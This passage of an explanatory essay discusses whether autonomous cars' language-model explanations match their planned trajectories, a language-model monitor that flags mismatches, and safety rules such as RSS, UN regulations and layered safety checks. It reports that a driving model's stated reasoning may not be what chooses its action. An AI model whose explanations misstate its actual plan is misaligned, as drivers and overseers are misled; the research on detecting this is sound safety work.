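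Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the trajectory. Unlike the left-or-right test, this comparison took the road's layout into account, so bends can't explain the mismatches. Seven of the 26 mismatched trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

Reliability also varied with the task. Explanations were reliable in 61 of 75 cases when the car kept to its lane, but in only 16 of 42 when it changed lanes. They were reliable in three of the eight yielding cases, but eight is too few to say much. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, and one person labelled most of them, so these aren't the rates a passenger would experience on an ordinary trip.

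Still, this pattern is bad for trust calibration. Someone who rides mostly on easy roads would see many sensible explanations for staying in lane and following the car ahead. She might then believe the explanation for a difficult merge, where it is much more likely to be wrong. Kaufman and colleagues cite research in which people without expertise tended to miss wrong explanations. They expect errors about driving to be easier to spot, since most people know the basics. That is plausible when an explanation misidentifies a pedestrian as a cyclist, but less so when it places a vehicle one lane away from its actual position.

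An explanation is most misleading when it describes the right action but the car is planning the wrong one. If the screen in a supervised car showed "Slowing for the red light" while the plan was to keep going, the driver would have a good reason not to brake. Without the message, she might notice sooner that the car wasn't slowing. At 15 metres per second, each second of delay would take her 15 metres closer to the junction.

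### Making explanations match the driving

Before a car shows an explanation or follows a plan, it could check that the two match. Yu and colleagues built a monitor in which a language model compares the explanation with the planned trajectory. Adding lane information raised the monitor's F1 score, which falls with missed mismatches and false alarms, from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82, depending on the language model. The monitor flagged most of the unsafe trajectories that contradicted a reliable explanation. But false alarms were common, and the car would be harder to predict if it braked at each one.

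Training can also make a model's reasoning more faithful, but rewarding better driving isn't enough. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The trajectories often improved even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The researchers then trained a model with an extra reward for reasoning that matched the scene, followed from one step to the next and fitted the final action. Its faithfulness score was 4% higher than with the best existing method and 18% higher than with training on trajectory error alone. They acknowledge that a model could pass these checks and still not use its stated reasoning to choose its action.

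*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) changes the training examples. A rule-based planner chooses a trajectory and records which constraints and safety checks led to it, and software turns that record into an explanation. Each explanation therefore gives the real reason for the planner's choice. A network trained on these examples might still learn to imitate the planner's choices directly from the images without relying on the text, so it would need the same editing tests as the other models.

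For a passenger, a simpler message such as "Stopping" or "Turning left" may be better. Software can produce it directly from the chosen trajectory, without using a language model to generate a reason, so the message will match the plan. In a driverless taxi, this would give passengers the early warning they seem to value. In a supervised car, it would be much like the "how" message that led drivers in Koo's study to run over the edge of the road. The driver would also need to see what the car had detected, in time to notice if something was missing.

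## How far may a car copy human driving before safety and law must stop it?

A car can signal its intentions clearly and still break the law. People speed, roll through stop signs and cross solid lines to get past parked vans, and software that copies them will do the same. But a car that never does these things holds up traffic that is flowing above the limit, stops fully where the driver behind expects it to roll through, and waits behind a parked van until the van moves.

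These habits call for different answers. Speeding saves the driver time but puts other people at risk. Rolling slowly through an empty junction rarely hurts anyone, but Tesla still had to recall software that did it. Crossing a solid line to pass a van helps the driver and everyone queuing behind, and Waymo's cars now do it. One approach is to write down the duties careful drivers have to each other and let a car copy people only when it meets those duties.

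### A minimum gap with a proof behind it

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed such limits in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. They start from the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A driver can't guard against everything. When cars surround her on a freeway, she can't protect herself if they all swerve into her, and she can avoid such positions only by staying parked. So drivers make reasonable assumptions about how badly others might behave, and RSS expresses those assumptions as numbers.

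Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distrust the alternative of proving safety by counting miles. Their target is one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they estimate for human drivers, and they calculate that demonstrating it would take about 30 billion miles. Waymo's fleet, at the 15 million miles a month it drove in late 2025, would need 167 years to cover that distance. By their reasoning, every change to the planning software would also restart the count.

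RSS has five rules. A car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or take right of way that others haven't given it. It must also be careful where it can't see well, and avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum following distance. Suppose the car in front is travelling at speed u and brakes as hard as it reasonably might, at a rate B. The car behind is travelling at speed v and takes a response time ρ to react. In the worst case it speeds up at a rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate b until it stops. Its total stopping distance is:

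**vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b**

The car in front stops in u²/2B, so the gap has to cover the difference:

**minimum gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B**

If this is negative, the minimum is zero. Comparing where the two cars stop is enough because b is smaller than B. Once the two speeds match, the front car slows faster than the one behind, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

Suppose one car is following another, both at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), when the front car brakes at its maximum of 8 metres per second squared. The rear car takes half a second to respond. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during that time, it covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the gap must be at least 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres,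 to avoid a collision. If the rear car brakes at 6 metres per second squared instead, the minimum gap falls to 22 metres.

| Braking ahead (m/s²) | Braking behind (m/s²) | Minimum gap | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 22.0 m | 1.1 s |
| 8 | 4 | 40.4 m | 2.0 s |
| 10 | 4 | 45.4 m | 2.3 s |
| Stops instantly | 4 | 65.4 m | 3.3 s |

The road, the speeds and the formula are the same in every row, so the assumptions alone determine how cautious the car is. They also affect everyone else, because longer gaps mean a lane can carry fewer cars. A lane of 4.5-metre cars would carry about 1,600 an hour if they all kept the 40-metre gap, and about 2,700 with the 22-metre gap.

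A car that follows more closely must commit to braking harder. At a gap of 22 metres, it must be ready to brake at 6 metres per second squared, about twice as hard as in the aggressive driving style that Ekman and colleagues tested on a Swedish track. It must also be able to brake that hard on the road it is on, which may be wet.

If a car starts at a safe distance and brakes as RSS requires whenever the gap becomes too small, it can never hit the car in front, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to prove the same result for motion along the lane. It also turns the verified model into code that can test simulated cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that if everyone on the road followed RSS, there would be no crashes.

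### What the proof leaves out

If the formula assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared and it brakes at 9, the guarantee no longer holds. A higher assumed figure makes the guarantee more reliable but the car more cautious, as the last row of the table shows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this and want regulators to set the numbers, with different values for rain or ice. This is reasonable, since a company shouldn't decide alone how much risk the public accepts, but it works only if regulators are willing to choose them.

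The proof also assumes the car's measurements are correct. No following distance would have helped a Waymo that didn't recognise the cones closing a freeway lane. Mobileye addresses this with at least two independent sensing systems able to detect any object. Later researchers have tried to make the rules account for uncertain perception, and *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, cites work on this and on safe swerving.

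RSS permits assertive driving and forbids aggressive driving, but *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that the line between them depends on what a particular society accepts. The paper also objects that RSS expresses its rules as equations of motion, so nobody can use logic to deduce what they together require a car to do. It adds a formal logic of obligation and permission to make this possible. Adjusting RSS's numbers for each country partly answers the first objection, although numbers can't capture every local custom.

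RSS's most serious gap for predictability is that it does little to prevent needless caution. Suppose a car brakes at 7 metres per second squared for a shadow, and the driver behind runs into it. Under RSS, the driver behind was following too closely and the car broke none of the five rules, because its braking was within the assumed limit of 8.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to avoid timid driving, which they say would confuse other drivers and block traffic. For example, they reject a rule that a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, because a car that followed it would be overcautious in most societies. Rejecting this rule allows a car to take more gaps but doesn't require it to take any, so whether it takes one still depends on the driving objective.

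### Comparing the car with a good driver

A behavioural benchmark compares a car's behaviour with what a good driver would have done in the same situation. Waymo's model, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), represents a driver who is never drunk, drowsy or distracted and always watches the developing conflict. This is a stricter comparison than ordinary crash statistics.

The UN published similar models of "competent and careful" drivers in 2023. These models cover dangerous moments such as another vehicle cutting in or the vehicle ahead slowing down (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025, *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*). A car that does better than the model counts as safer than a competent and careful driver.

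Suppose a van cuts in front of a car while travelling 10 metres per second slower. A model driver who reacts after one second and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared gets 18.3 metres closer to the van before their speeds match. She avoids a crash if the van cuts in 20 metres ahead, but not if it cuts in 15 metres ahead. An autonomous car that brakes equally hard but reacts in half a second gets only 13.3 metres closer, so it avoids a crash in both cases.

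A car could also outperform the model by driving needlessly slowly. If it had been travelling 5 metres per second slower, it would get only 7.1 metres closer to the van, even with the slower reaction. This kind of test can catch a car that responds too late or too weakly, but it can't fail one for driving too slowly. Suryana and colleagues argue that these situations are ethically straightforward because avoiding the crash benefits everybody. At an ordinary left turn, people's interests conflict.

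### The law on careful driving, and on slowness

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a car must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must show that it complies with traffic rules.

The rules come in two versions. According to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026), UN Regulation No. 185 is meant for places where regulators approve vehicles before sale, including the EU and Japan, and will be binding there. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the US, China and Canada, which each decide whether to write it into their own law. Both versions cover driverless cars and self-driving cars that may ask a person to take over, but not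 driver assistance.

As of early December 2026, Regulation No. 185 is not in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. So UN News' forecast that the rules would take effect in roughly a month can't apply to this regulation. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley Austin expects that the US will almost certainly not copy the other version into its regulations.

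Regulators have not supplied the numbers that RSS needs. The draft that Sidley quotes requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", but it sets no measurable limits. Each manufacturer must instead make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk. A UN meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* confirms that the rules rely more on safety cases and on monitoring cars in service than on pass-or-fail tests. The EU's existing regulation on fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, also calls for manufacturers to document that their cars are free of unreasonable risk to passengers and other road users.

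Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard, calling for cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. A timid car could meet such a standard just by being safe. Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of the UN rules also addresses unreasonable disruption to traffic, which is the closest any of these standards comes to forbidding needless slowness.

How much the paragraph forbids is still under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a British proposal from April for official guidance on the paragraph. Under the proposal, a car would not break the rule by joining from a ramp, slowing for a traffic light or waiting at an unprotected turn, even though other drivers have to adjust their speed. This is sensible, because otherwise almost any driving in traffic would count as disruption. But an overcautious car waits too long at unprotected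 turns. If it lets an eight-second gap go by, somebody has to judge whether that was ordinary waiting or unreasonable disruption, and the rules contain no figure to help them.

A second British proposal, from May, would require manufacturers to explain how they apply the "competent and careful" standard and allow for national differences. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) reports that manufacturers could use either a model driver or a behaviour-based approach. The behaviour-based approach leaves more room to consider whether a car takes its turn. The guidance could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

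Monitoring may also miss some overly cautious driving. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions and emergency manoeuvres as reportable events, so some cases of phantom braking might appear in the reports, but they do not list waiting too long at a junction.

The rules also restrict how a car may copy people. They are written for software that doesn't change its driving by learning on the road, so a car couldn't gradually pick up its owner's habits. A manufacturer could still train a driving style in advance and include it in the safety case.

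### When experts would cross the line

When a car is behind a slow or stationary vehicle, its duty to obey traffic law can conflict with its duty not to disrupt traffic. Suryana and colleagues asked 18 specialists, 12 from academia and six from industry, about such a case. In a short video, an automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting catches up with a cyclist riding at half its speed. The car may not cross the solid double yellow lines into the other lane, which is empty at that moment, and no safe passing zone is in view.

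The researchers asked what would happen next and why. Many of the experts who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist said its makers would have programmed it to obey the law and avoid risk. But only one, a specialist in automated vehicle law, said it *should* stay behind. Several others said it should cross the lines and pass.

The experts had reasons for overtaking the cyclist besides the passenger's meeting. A long queue behind the car could tempt other drivers into riskier manoeuvres, and the cyclist may feel stressed with a car close behind her. Steady traffic also produces fewer emissions. People may reject cars whose behaviour seems senseless to them, and one expert said that staying behind with an empty lane alongside would look "stupid" to human drivers.

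The same expert thought that a car should stop at a red light even when there is no danger, because stopping shows respect for shared rules. Another would let a car exceed the speed limit if keeping to it among faster traffic was more dangerous, but would not let it copy drivers who ignore the rules at roundabouts. The experts wanted any breach to serve a purpose that other people share, and they did not accept local habit as a sufficient reason.

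Suryana and colleagues draw three guidelines from the interviews:

- Safety always comes first.
- Where strict obedience would defeat other legitimate aims, such as comfort or traffic flow, the car should do what is practical, provided that safety is fully maintained.
- Obeying the law remains the default, and any departure from it should be tightly limited and justified.

A car needs a long stretch of clear road to cross the centre line and pass a cyclist safely. Suppose the car travels at 12 metres per second, the cyclist rides at 6, and the car must gain 30 metres on her to complete the pass. This takes five seconds, during which the car and an oncoming car at the same speed each cover 60 metres. RSS also requires enough distance for both cars to stop if they meet head-on. If the passing car brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the oncoming one at 3, with the same response time and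 acceleration as before, that adds another 55 metres. The passing car therefore needs about 175 metres of clear road, and more if the oncoming driver reacts slowly. Road authorities often paint solid lines where drivers can't see that far, so a lane that looks empty is not enough to justify crossing them.

Passing a stationary van is easier to justify than passing a moving cyclist. At the same speed, the car spends less time on the wrong side of the road when passing the van, and it may have no other way forward. Behind the cyclist, the car can keep moving until it reaches a better place to pass.

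The study is a useful source of reasons but weak evidence of how many experts would accept a breach. The researchers asked for predictions, so participants who said what the car *should* do volunteered that opinion. Nearly all participants worked in the Netherlands, the US or the UK, and they were interviewed as experts rather than as the cyclist, the passenger or the driver behind. Several also assumed that the person in the car would take the wheel and pass, which a passenger in a driverless taxi can't do.

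Another expert pointed out that British law lets drivers overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph in this situation. A car that does so breaks no rule, and other drivers can learn to expect it to pass. Writing exceptions into traffic law has a clear advantage over leaving each company to invent its own.

### Adding limits to a learned style

Engineers can combine a style learned from people with fixed limits in several ways. The mildest acts only during training. Shang and colleagues, whose DriveDPO system learns from pairs of trajectories, first set a target probability for each trajectory:

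**target probability ∝ (similarity to the human driver)^w₁ × (safety score)^w₂**

If the two weights are equal, a trajectory with half the safety score of another must be twice as similar to the human driver's to get the same probability. A trajectory that leaves the road has a safety score of zero, so its probability is zero however similar it is. But the formula only shapes what the network learns and doesn't prevent mistakes on the road. It can also teach the network to be too cautious, because the safety score is based on recorded traffic, which never makes room for a merging car.

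**Ranked rules** apply while the car is driving. The order might be avoiding collisions, then obeying the law, making progress and riding smoothly. The car compares trajectories on collision risk first and considers the next item only to break a tie. The car therefore can't accept slightly more risk to save a lot of time, as it could with a weighted sum. Waymo's fix after the school-bus incidents was a ranking of this kind.

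But exact ties almost never happen. If waiting at a left turn has a crash risk of 1 in 100 million and going has a risk of 2 in 100 million, the car will wait, however long the queue behind it. Engineers can fix this by treating all risks below some level, such as 1 in 10 million, as equal. The car would still be stuck, though, if its predictor never gave a risk below 1 in 10,000, like the one in the earlier left-turn example.

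The law is especially hard to rank against a car's other objectives. A car that puts the law above progress will wait behind a parked van if passing it means crossing a solid line, while one that puts progress first will roll through empty stop signs. The experts' guidelines fit neither order, because they put progress above the law only under certain conditions. Engineers would have to specify those conditions, for instance by letting the car cross a solid line only at low speed, to pass something stationary, with enough clear road ahead. Tesla's rolling stops had similar conditions and still led to a recall, so a company can't rely on careful conditions alone to make a breach acceptable.

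**Constraints** rule out some trajectories, and the car uses the learned style to choose among the rest. Examples are the caps on collision risk and on the effect on other people, which would apply to every rider's settings. The car becomes too cautious when the constraints rule out every way of making a manoeuvre. For example, a car changing lanes at 20 metres per second might be required to keep the full RSS distance on both sides. It would need 22 metres to the car ahead, 40 metres to the car behind and 4.5 metres for its own length, or about 67 metres in all. If everyone in the next lane follows at two seconds, the gaps are only 40 metres long and the car can never move over. A human driver would signal, start to move over and rely on someone to slow down.

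RSS makes constraints quick to calculate by treating each nearby vehicle separately. For each vehicle, it limits how much the car may accelerate, and the car obeys the strictest limit. The limits can't contradict each other, because none ever requires the car to speed up. But because the car always obeys the strictest limit, a single false detection is enough to make it brake. If the car wrongly judges each of ten nearby objects dangerous once every 1,000 minutes, it will brake unnecessarily about once every 100 minutes.

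**A separate safety check** inspects the learned planner's output without changing the planner itself. If a planned trajectory breaks a rule, the check replaces it with a simple fallback, usually braking. Engineers like this arrangement because the check can be small enough to verify mathematically, unlike the learned planner.

The planner and the check may disagree about normal driving. Suppose the planner has learned from people who follow at 1.1 seconds, while the check requires 2 seconds. The planner closes the gap, the check brakes, the planner closes it again, and the driver behind sees brake lights flashing for no visible reason. Training the planner with the check switched on would stop this, but the planner may then learn to leave gaps even larger than 2 seconds. It would be better for the check to respond in proportion to the risk. If another car has merged into the gap and is not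 slowing, the autonomous car can ease off the accelerator to restore the distance without startling anyone, although it gives up the strict guarantee while it does so.

False alarms also matter. A car that makes ten plans a second makes 36,000 an hour, so a check that wrongly rejects one plan in 100,000 will intervene about every three hours. Engineers could remove most of these interventions by having the check wait until three more plans in a row have failed, but this would add 0.3 seconds to the response time. In the earlier example, with the rear car braking at 6 metres per second squared, that delay would increase the minimum following distance from 22 metres to 30.5.
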